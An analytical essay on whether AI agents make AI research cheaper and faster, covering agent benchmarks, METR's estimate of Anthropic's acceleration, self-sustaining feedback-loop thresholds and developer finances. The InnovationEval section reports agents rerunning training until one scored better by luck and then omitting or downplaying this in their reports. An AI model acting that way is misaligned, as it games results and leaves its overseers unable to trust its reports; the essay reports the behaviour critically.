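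At a frontier company, the multiplier could save much more money than replacing people would save in pay. Suppose a project needs $1 million of chip time when a person directs it. An agent that replaced that person might save $9,000 in pay, but a multiplier of 2.3 would save about $565,000 in compute. This assumes that the multiplier holds for large experiments, which nobody has shown. Every TasteVal problem fits on a single chip, and scoring a result typically takes less than ten minutes.

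The problems also have a clear measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it from the models on four problems, the multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few problems, and the comparison favors the experts, who could see their scores. Still, a company can't assume that an agent will be as efficient when nobody has defined what counts as progress.

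Newer agents reach a good result much sooner, and the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, ignoring how much compute they used, has doubled only about every 15 months and shows no sign of accelerating. The apple-picking model would predict roughly this pattern for agents that are getting faster at finding the easy improvements.

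Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model check 540 of the models' final submissions for new ideas. It found many combinations and some modifications of known methods, but nothing that it classified as invented. The experts' submissions contained no inventions either. People and agents could both do well on these problems without inventing anything, so the test provides little evidence about whether agents could invent something if they had to.

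The experts accounted for chance better. The best of them measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether its result was due to chance. Agents working on NanoGPT also mistook chance improvements for real ones.

Having an agent think more seems to help, but it is expensive. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, which raised its multiplier by a factor of 1.38 (interval 0.86 to 2.18) and the total cost by 53%. On the current trend, waiting about six weeks for a better model would have the same effect.

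A related test bears on the claim that agents won't help much until they are better than people at predicting which experiments will work. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions of the experiments and earlier results. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error from guessing that each score will equal the previous one and the minimum error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it by October 2030. Models are improving, but Jaffe and Sherburn don't report how well people do at this task, so it's unclear whether models have overtaken the experts.

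### Matching a published discovery

For InnovationEval, Epoch AI asked two agents to find a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which requires more than using known methods well (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the published technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time, which would cost $7,500 at Jaffe and Sherburn's price, a budget similar to that of a NanoGPT run.

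Fable 5's method achieved no real improvement. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over an existing method, but its technique made training much slower. At similar training times, it achieved only 15% of that gain, apparently by copying earlier methods.

The agents had trouble carrying out good ideas as well as coming up with them. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out later and were probably trained on the SDPO paper, still failed to match its result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several experiments went badly. Fable 5 fell short even when given the paper's text.

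Owen and Bye also found that they couldn't trust the agents' reports. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by luck. Fable 5 said it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both reports described the agents' methods in detail but didn't make clear that they were unhelpful, already known, or both.

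Checking such work costs money. A NanoGPT run takes 86 seconds on eight chips, so repeating it 40 times costs only about $19 at $2.50 per chip-hour. But if a company could confirm a new method only with a $1 million training run, checking one false claim would cost more than a hundred times as much as the agent that made it.

InnovationEval is a weaker test of cost than it looks, because it doesn't estimate what SDPO cost its inventors, including their failed ideas. Epoch AI also chose a technique already known to work. Most research projects don't lead to a discovery like that, and a typical human team with 3,000 hours of chip time might also have found nothing. A fairer comparison would give the same task to several human teams that hadn't read the paper. Still, the result suggests that a company can't yet ask an agent for a specific kind of discovery and expect to get it.

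### Agents at work inside OpenAI

The agents in these tests worked without people choosing their tasks or correcting their work. In a company, researchers can give agents the work that agents do well and do the rest themselves. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents finished without help an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October 2026, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models.

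An agent that fails half the time can still save money if failures are easy to notice. Suppose a task would cost W in a researcher's time, the agent succeeds with probability p, and checking the result costs q. If the researcher does the work personally whenever the agent fails, it is worth trying the agent if an attempt costs less than

p × W − q

For a three-hour task at $150 an hour, W is $450, and half an hour of checking costs $75. At a success rate of 46%, an attempt is worth up to $132. If the other kinds of task took equally long, an attempt would be worth about $280 for monitoring and less than $40 for serving code. A researcher who knows which tasks suit an agent can therefore save a lot of money, even if the agent would be a poor replacement for the researcher.

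This calculation counts only the time saved. Agents can also do work that nobody would otherwise do, such as watching a training run overnight. W understates the value of that work if it prevents an expensive failure.

The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports spending of up to $23,000 a day. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, an eight-hour day of a researcher's time costs $1,200, half as much as the median researcher's AI use. If labor and AI were the only costs, the researcher would have to produce three times as much as without AI to keep the cost of each result the same.

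The real requirement is lower. With the 60% margin from the earlier example, the AI would cost OpenAI only 40% of the list price, and output would have to rise by only 80%. Researchers also use expensive experiment compute, so adding agents raises the total cost of research by a smaller percentage. If salaries are a third of development costs, as estimated earlier, a researcher paid $1,200 a day would account for $3,600 of daily spending. Adding AI at the list price of $2,400 would then require 67% more output, and adding it at OpenAI's own cost of $960 would require 27% more. Many researchers at OpenAI presumably earn far more than $300,000, which would lower the requirement further.

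OpenAI's spending shows that it expects agents to be worth the money, but not that they are. Researchers who don't pay for their own AI use have little reason to stop when the returns get small. A success rate on selected tasks doesn't show whether agents are worth the money either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the overall effect on a company's pace, which is a separate measurement.

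### Reasons for the different results

The three tests that Epoch AI, METR, and Jaffe and Sherburn ran differ in several ways at once.

| Test | Starting point | Limit for each agent | Work by people | Newest model without inside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT | A method that 78 records had already improved | $10,000 | Earlier records | Opus 4.8 |
| TasteVal | New problems | 40 chip-hours | Attempts at the same problems | Opus 5.5 |
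| InnovationEval | A strong existing method | 3,000 chip-hours | One published discovery | Fable 5 |

Newer models explain only part of the difference, because Opus 4.8 was tested on both NanoGPT and TasteVal. When Opus 4.8 did all the work on the TasteVal problems, including the coding, its multiplier was 0.80, somewhat less efficient than the best expert. But it cost only about $200 an attempt, including chip time, or about a forty-fifth as much. On NanoGPT, it ended up costing more than people.

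The most likely reason is that the TasteVal problems were new, while people had already spent two years on NanoGPT. A new problem has many easy improvements left, and agents are good at finding those. This explanation would conflict with the apple-picking model if only people had worked on NanoGPT, because in that model earlier human work shouldn't change the comparison. But agents had also contributed, and volunteers may have used AI to prepare their records, so some of the improvements an agent could find had probably already been made.

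The size of the budget matters too. TasteVal stopped after $100 of chip time, before agents had much chance to run out of ideas. On NanoGPT, METR kept paying for days after easy gains had become scarce. A developer with thousands of small, neglected problems is in a situation more like TasteVal. If it instead wants to improve a training method that its best researchers have been refining for years, its situation is more like NanoGPT, and its experiments also cost far more.

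A clear score isn't enough to make a problem suitable for agents. InnovationEval also gave agents measures to improve, but the agents still failed. They needed a technique that went beyond recombining familiar parts, and they had to make it work in practice. TasteVal didn't require such a technique, and the best gains on NanoGPT came from familiar kinds of changes.

Choosing what to work on seems harder for agents than improving a score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with experienced researchers' preferences. Across 92 pairs, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, and people agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. The researchers' preferences could be wrong, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked.

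METR found a similar split in its latest tests, which use newer models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's time-horizon measurements. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

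This may be partly because of how developers train models. Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it might take months to find out whether the choice was right. If this explanation is correct, agents could keep getting cheaper and better at optimizing a given measure while people still decide what to measure. The saving would then depend on how much of a company's research consists of such optimization.

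### A test that could decide the question

The most useful experiment would compare people, agents, and people working with agents on the same research problems, giving each group the same total budget for wages, tokens and chips. METR thinks comparing people with and without AI would be very informative, though difficult to organize. People who use agents efficiently should do at least as well as either people or agents alone, but METR points to evidence that people sometimes do worse with AI than without it.

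A frontier developer could randomly assign problems from its own research to the three kinds of team, giving some teams $10,000, some $100,000 and some $1 million. The problems should include both new ones and some its researchers have worked on for years. The developer would then test the teams' methods in larger training runs and include the cost of having people check the work in each team's spending. It would also have to count failed projects, which the comparison with SDPO does not adequately do.

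The results at the largest budgets would matter most. If agents mostly stopped finding improvements by $10,000, a developer could use them for cheap gains but would still need people for sustained progress. If agents kept pace with people up to $1 million, the expenditure horizon would no longer be a useful limit. METR says that keeping pace like this across frontier AI research would count as automated AI R&D under many definitions.

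Giving each kind of team ten problems at each budget would cost about $33 million, plus the cost of the larger training runs needed to test the teams' methods. The $33 million is less than 0.1% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026.

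## How much AI has sped up progress so far, and whether the speed-up feeds itself

Agents can take over much of a company's work without speeding up its progress nearly as much. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code to the company's codebase each day as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

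Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes for one class of software error, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't make Anthropic's next model arrive four years sooner.

Coding is also only part of research. If research output has an elasticity of one third with respect to code, eight times as much code doubles output. If the elasticity is 0.1, output rises by only 23%. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried several standard economic models, and a researcher's effective output more than doubled in all of them. This result assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

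The share of work that agents do is also a poor guide to speed. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but in August 2026 it "led" only 26% of the company's AI research work. If agents finished that 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 35% faster. Anthropic has already run into this kind of limit, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

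Staff surveys give much higher estimates. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a literal fourfold gain would make AI as useful to Anthropic as having its technical staff do all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI. Redwood Research considers a gain that large very unlikely.

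Survey estimates of the speed-up depend heavily on how the question is worded. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. By October, Anthropic employees voting in informal Slack polls estimated that they were sped up by a factor of about 12.

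### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR has also tried to measure the pace of progress itself. A METR team equivalent to two or three full-time staff worked inside Anthropic for the eleven weeks ending on October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free tokens but no payment. METR saw the scores of unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

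The main evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the score has risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
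| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR assumes task difficulty is distributed, and most of these versions fit the data about equally well. Most of the team settled on a figure of around two. Their judgment also relied on evidence that Anthropic didn't let them publish.

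METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration isn't real. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. Adding Anthropic's internal models makes that reading much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a mixture of the two, with a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one, also fits quite well. The distinction matters for payback because a faster pace benefits the developer every year, while a jump does so only once.

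### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagree on how much is due to AI. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that would have taken a day or two to code and now try far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

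A good rival explanation is that Anthropic may have got its recent boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, as OpenAI had about a year earlier. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, that progress at the frontier had already roughly doubled in speed that year, when reasoning models arrived. Nearly all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models didn't speed up like this until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Nobody credited coding agents with the earlier change, because agents weren't yet good enough.

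This would explain why the faster pace has lasted, since OpenAI's has lasted too. METR may have evidence against it, but outsiders can't check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld this information because it could speed up other developers. METR also said that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

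The agents still mostly assist human researchers. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

Even so, a gain of this size could pay for itself. If AI is responsible for 80% of an acceleration from 1 to 1.9, each year it adds about 0.72 years of progress at the old pace. With the invented numbers from the break-even example, that is worth $3.6 billion a year. Subtracting $1 billion for running the agents leaves enough to recover the $2 billion training cost in about nine months. METR's range also includes slower paces. If the true pace is 1.4 and AI's share is the same, recovering the training cost takes more than three years. If the true pace is 1.1, the gain doesn't cover the cost of running the agents.

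### The threshold of dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic meets the threshold if overall AI capabilities are improving, or the company expects them to improve, at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automation is the cause, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

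Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version was less definite, with a central estimate of just under a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

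METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of July 15 were low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In its early November stock-market filing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

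We can't settle this from the published numbers. The policy compares today's pace with the fastest sustained past rate, while METR used the average rate over 19 months. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow during those months, which METR thinks is possible, the acceleration under the policy's definition is smaller. The policy also refers to overall capabilities, whereas the index mostly measures performance on well-specified tasks.

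### When a speed-up feeds itself

A company whose progress has doubled in speed may stay at that pace, slow down again, or keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues work out which will happen by following a gain in algorithmic efficiency through a feedback loop. More efficient algorithms produce a more capable model from the same training compute, and that model helps researchers improve the algorithms' efficiency further.

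Efficiency also affects research directly, because each discovery can make the next one harder or easier to find. Let d be the percentage change in the rate of new improvements when efficiency rises by 1% and AI's help stays the same. Let q be the percentage change in capability that the same 1% produces, and p the percentage change in the rate of new improvements when capability rises by 1%. Progress accelerates on its own, with no growth in staff or chips, if

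d + p × q > 1

The dividing line is 1 because acceleration depends on the rate of improvement relative to what already exists. If efficiency doubles and researchers then add improvements twice as fast, efficiency keeps growing by the same percentage each year. The growth rate rises only if researchers add improvements more than twice as fast.

Suppose d is 0.2, q is 2 and p is 0.3. Then d + p × q is 0.8, so any burst of progress fades. If models become more useful to researchers and p rises to 0.5, the sum is 1.2 and progress speeds up. In Jones's equation, d is 1 − β. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, d is well below 1, but those industries had no p × q term.

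The sum can cross 1 and later fall back, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. This can happen because AI may help with only some of the algorithms that go into a model, and it may run out of ways to improve them. For example, suppose two processes each use half of the compute for training, and agents can improve only one of them. Making that one ten times as efficient makes training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient, and further improvements to it can never bring the total gain above two. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and least with designing new architectures.

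### The 15% threshold

To apply the condition to real companies, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it as the product of three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

Here the return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. It is similar to r, except that research effort includes compute as well as people. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Staff numbers at frontier companies and the stock of AI chips have each roughly tripled every year, so research effort triples too, whatever the mix of people and chips. The return to research is then ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

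For the last quantity, they compare models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index with the compute used to train them. The score rises by about 6.5 points for every unit on a natural-log scale, or 4.5 points for every doubling. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute. The gain in research effort per index point therefore has to exceed

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

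For the speed-up to feed itself, the 4.5 index points gained each time efficiency doubles must also double research effort. That means each point must make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by 15%.

The actual gain is the weakest part of the calculation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, at a time when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If researchers became four times as productive in between, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain per point is

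ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

That is 9%, a little over half of what the condition requires. Each doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by about 48%, but it needs to rise by 100%. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, researchers would have needed to become nearly 12 times as productive.

The 9% is probably too high for that period. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and note that research also depends on inputs other than labor. If labor has an elasticity of one half, making it four times as productive only doubles research effort, and the gain per point falls to about 4%. The fourfold figure also comes from people using Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, so the calculation divides one model's benefit by another model's score. But an average over the whole period would not show any recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues believe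 the gain per point has been rising.

The 15% is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms improve. The table shows what it would be at the other published rates they collect, with everything else unchanged.

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain per index point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (frontier models, main training stage) | 0.83 | 18% |
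| 3-fold (their choice) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (everything that goes into a model) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (a newer estimate of the same) | 2.10 | 7% |

At the tenfold rate, Ho's best guess, a 9% gain would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though a 4% gain still wouldn't. So the result that AI progress doesn't yet sustain itself is reasonable but not robust. In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham themselves call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

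The threshold is based on the assumption that better algorithms are as good as more compute, and it could be higher if that is wrong. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable algorithms have worked best at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to exploit them, after which capability stagnates. But developers may have found algorithms of this kind only because they were looking for ways to use ever more compute. If compute stopped growing, agents could look for a different kind.

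A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still make a big difference while staff and chips keep growing. With a gain of 9% per point, the product of the three quantities is about 0.56. Growth in staff and chips then produces better models, which add 56% to the original growth in research effort. The improvements that follow add 56% of that, and so on. The total is

1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3

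So software progress would eventually settle at 2.3 times its old pace, or at about 1.4 times with a gain of 4% per point. METR's estimate that progress has doubled in speed is compatible with a feedback loop that levels off on its own. Progress that settles at around twice its old pace may be enough for a developer that only wants to recover its money.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

The loop requires AI to improve only at what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities, the ones that help find better algorithms. It doesn't depend on broad capabilities, which determine how much AI contributes to the economy. Algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster while AI's usefulness to most customers grew at an ordinary pace.

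Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much each further gain in algorithmic efficiency improves them. If each doubling of efficiency improves them less than the last, they can slow down even as narrow capabilities accelerate. This might happen if better algorithms are enough for AI to surpass people at optimizing code, while work in medicine or management requires data that nobody has collected.

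Anthropic's own tests show a gap of this kind. With each new model, the company measures how much faster Claude can make a program that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns against reading these numbers as real training speed-ups, because they depend on how much room for improvement the original program leaves.

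Claude's progress in choosing what to do next is less impressive. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked models to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, acting as judge, could see how the work had turned out. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But these moments were selected because the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

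In another experiment, Claude agents worked on the AI safety problem of training a strong model with a weaker one as its supervisor. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

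METR's estimate could likewise reflect a mostly narrow acceleration, because benchmarks tend to use tasks with clear answers. Such an acceleration would still save a developer money on training and running its models, but a year of this progress would be worth less if customers mainly wanted better judgment. In the break-even formula, V would then fall as s rose.

Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, but they expect some spillover. For instance, a system that only optimizes benchmarks might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

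### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) within a year. Cotra first works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be for overall progress to have doubled.

Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. Since compute is growing no faster than before, algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. If they used to contribute half of all progress, they must now be improving three times as fast, and if they contributed two thirds, 2.5 times as fast. Because METR's estimate and AI's share of it are both uncertain, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

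Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally, with an elasticity of one half each, so the speed-up in labor has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so researchers need an ever larger speed-up to maintain the new pace. Cotra's final figure is about 10, equivalent to every researcher doing ten days' work in a day. This is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in the Slack polls.

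The match is weaker support than it seems, because other assumptions also produce it. If the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, σ, is 0.7, the well-known estimate for American manufacturing, and experiment compute stays fixed, researchers would have to work about 12 times as fast to make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. That fits the polls at least as well as Cotra's figure. But Cotra's assumption puts no ceiling on the speed-up, whereas at σ = 0.7 algorithms can never improve more than about five times as fast as before, however fast the researchers get.

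METR's result counts against the most pessimistic view of how much experiments limit progress. At σ = 0.5, no amount of labor could make algorithms improve more than twice as fast, and doubling the pace of overall progress would require a larger speed-up than that. This argument fails if experiment compute has grown unusually quickly, or if the true acceleration is closer to 1.4 times.

Cotra's tenfold speed-up is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' result. Their condition concerns how much each further gain in capability adds, and a large speed-up today could have built up over many index points at 9% each. For algorithmic progress to double in pace again under Cotra's assumptions, researchers would have to become another four times as fast, for a total speed-up of about 40 times, even before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. The extrapolation requires the next models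 to produce that fourfold increase, and the models after them to produce another in less time. They won't do so without more staff and chips if the gain per index point has stayed near 9%, but they might if it has risen past the threshold since the spring.

The two analyses also cover different situations. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would accelerate if staff and chips were held fixed. Cotra extrapolates from a company that is adding both as quickly as it can, where progress can accelerate for a while even if the speed-up from the feedback loop alone would fade.

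Cotra's main support is that nothing has visibly stopped the acceleration yet. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it from continuing over the next year, although Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the individual bottlenecks. Forecasters have also tended to guess too low. Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026. But even if METR is right about the past year, one doubling is very little evidence about how the next one will go. Superintelligence would presumably also need the broad capabilities that the index measures poorly. Cotra's calculation is much more convincing as an estimate of how much AI already helps researchers than as a forecast.

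### What the economists want laboratories to publish

A few numbers that companies already have could narrow the disagreement considerably. Cunningham and colleagues ask first for the training compute of models released since 2024. Outsiders have only rough estimates of it, so they can't tell whether algorithms improve threefold or tenfold a year. The threshold is 15% at the threefold rate and 7% at the tenfold rate. Results at several scales would also show how much of the improvement depends on growing compute.

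They also want to know how research budgets divide between staff, experiments and running agents, and how each part has changed. Staff figures should separate researchers from engineers, and senior people from junior ones. Companies could also publish their total research spending with a price index, because chips get cheaper every year while wages don't.

The share of research spending that goes to running agents would provide a check on the 9% that doesn't depend on people's opinions of their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues infer from Villalobos and Atkinson's work on trading training compute for running compute that one extra index point is worth the same as having 15–30% more copies of the model. Multiplying this by the agents' share of research spending gives the gain in research effort per point. If the share is 10%, the gain is at most 3%. Even with the most favorable trade-off,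 agents would have to take up about half of all research spending for the gain to reach 15%. The method assumes that companies already spend the right amount on agents, which is doubtful when OpenAI's share has just grown 100-fold in six months. Still, if the share turned out to be a few percent, it would be hard to believe that an explosion is already under way.

A company could get more direct evidence by giving a new model to a random half of its researchers and comparing their results with those of the other half, who would keep the old one. It could also report what share of its technical advances came from AI, and how well agents do on real training problems at different levels of spending.

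Anthropic redacted some of this from METR's assessment, including the estimates of algorithmic progress, so companies may refuse to publish the most useful items for fear of helping their rivals. The request that is easiest to meet would reveal much less. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Doubling may be too small a change to ask about. If labor and compute matter equally, doubling the researchers raises output by 41% at σ = 1 and by 33% at σ = 0.5, a difference too small for a manager to judge. With ten times the researchers, output would be 3.2 times as high at σ = 1 and 1.8 times as high at σ = 0.5.

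## Whether the money spent comes back to the developer

Anthropic took in $17 billion from July to September 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, but had an operating loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Its expenses included research on models it hasn't released yet and a $2 billion non-cash charge for a program that matches employees' donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

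Compute and infrastructure accounted for nearly $10 billion of Anthropic's $17.5 billion in expenses for the quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is about 58 cents for every dollar of revenue. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates from the company's filing that the figure was $2.51 in early 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. It then rose because Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing power on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

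Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 exceeded its total compute costs by $7.3 billion. Its research compute for all of 2025 cost about $4.1 billion, so that research has probably earned back what was spent on compute, though not necessarily what was spent on salaries. But the accounts don't show how much of the return comes from using AI to do research, because Anthropic sells the same models that its researchers use.

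### What one generation of models earned

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a company can report yearly losses even when its models are profitable. In his example, a company trains a model for $100 million in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. It also spends $1 billion that year training the next model, so it reports a loss of $800 million for 2024 even though the first model earned twice what it cost to train.

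In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) tested this idea on GPT-5, OpenAI's main model from August to December 2025. They had figures only for the whole company, so they counted all of OpenAI's products during those four months. Revenue was about $6 billion and running the models cost about $4 billion, which left a gross profit of $2 billion. Staff, marketing and administration used up nearly all of that.

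OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5 came out. By that estimate, GPT-5 earned about 40 cents of gross profit for each dollar of research. At $0.5 billion of gross profit a month, OpenAI would have needed ten months to recover the $5 billion, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months.

The four-month window is a convention, as Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge. Counting the earlier research that also went into GPT-5 would make the result worse, while allowing for the part of the $5 billion that will help later models would make it better.

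Anthropic's latest quarter looks much more profitable. In 2025 it spent about 60% of its compute budget on research and 40% on serving customers. If that split held in the third quarter, it spent about $6 billion on compute for research and $4 billion on compute for customers, which leaves a gross profit of $13 billion, more than twice what it spent on research compute. This leaves out researchers' pay, which the GPT-5 estimate includes, but pay can't explain most of the difference.

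### The yearly bill for research agents

No developer publishes what it spends on running research agents, but we can make a rough estimate for OpenAI. Its median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day, or $600,000 over 250 workdays. OpenAI's staff grew from 3,000 to 4,000 in the second half of 2025. At that percentage growth rate, it would have had about 6,500 people by October 2026. If 60% of them work on research, the same share that Sevilla and colleagues use for research compute, the bill is about $2.3 billion a year.

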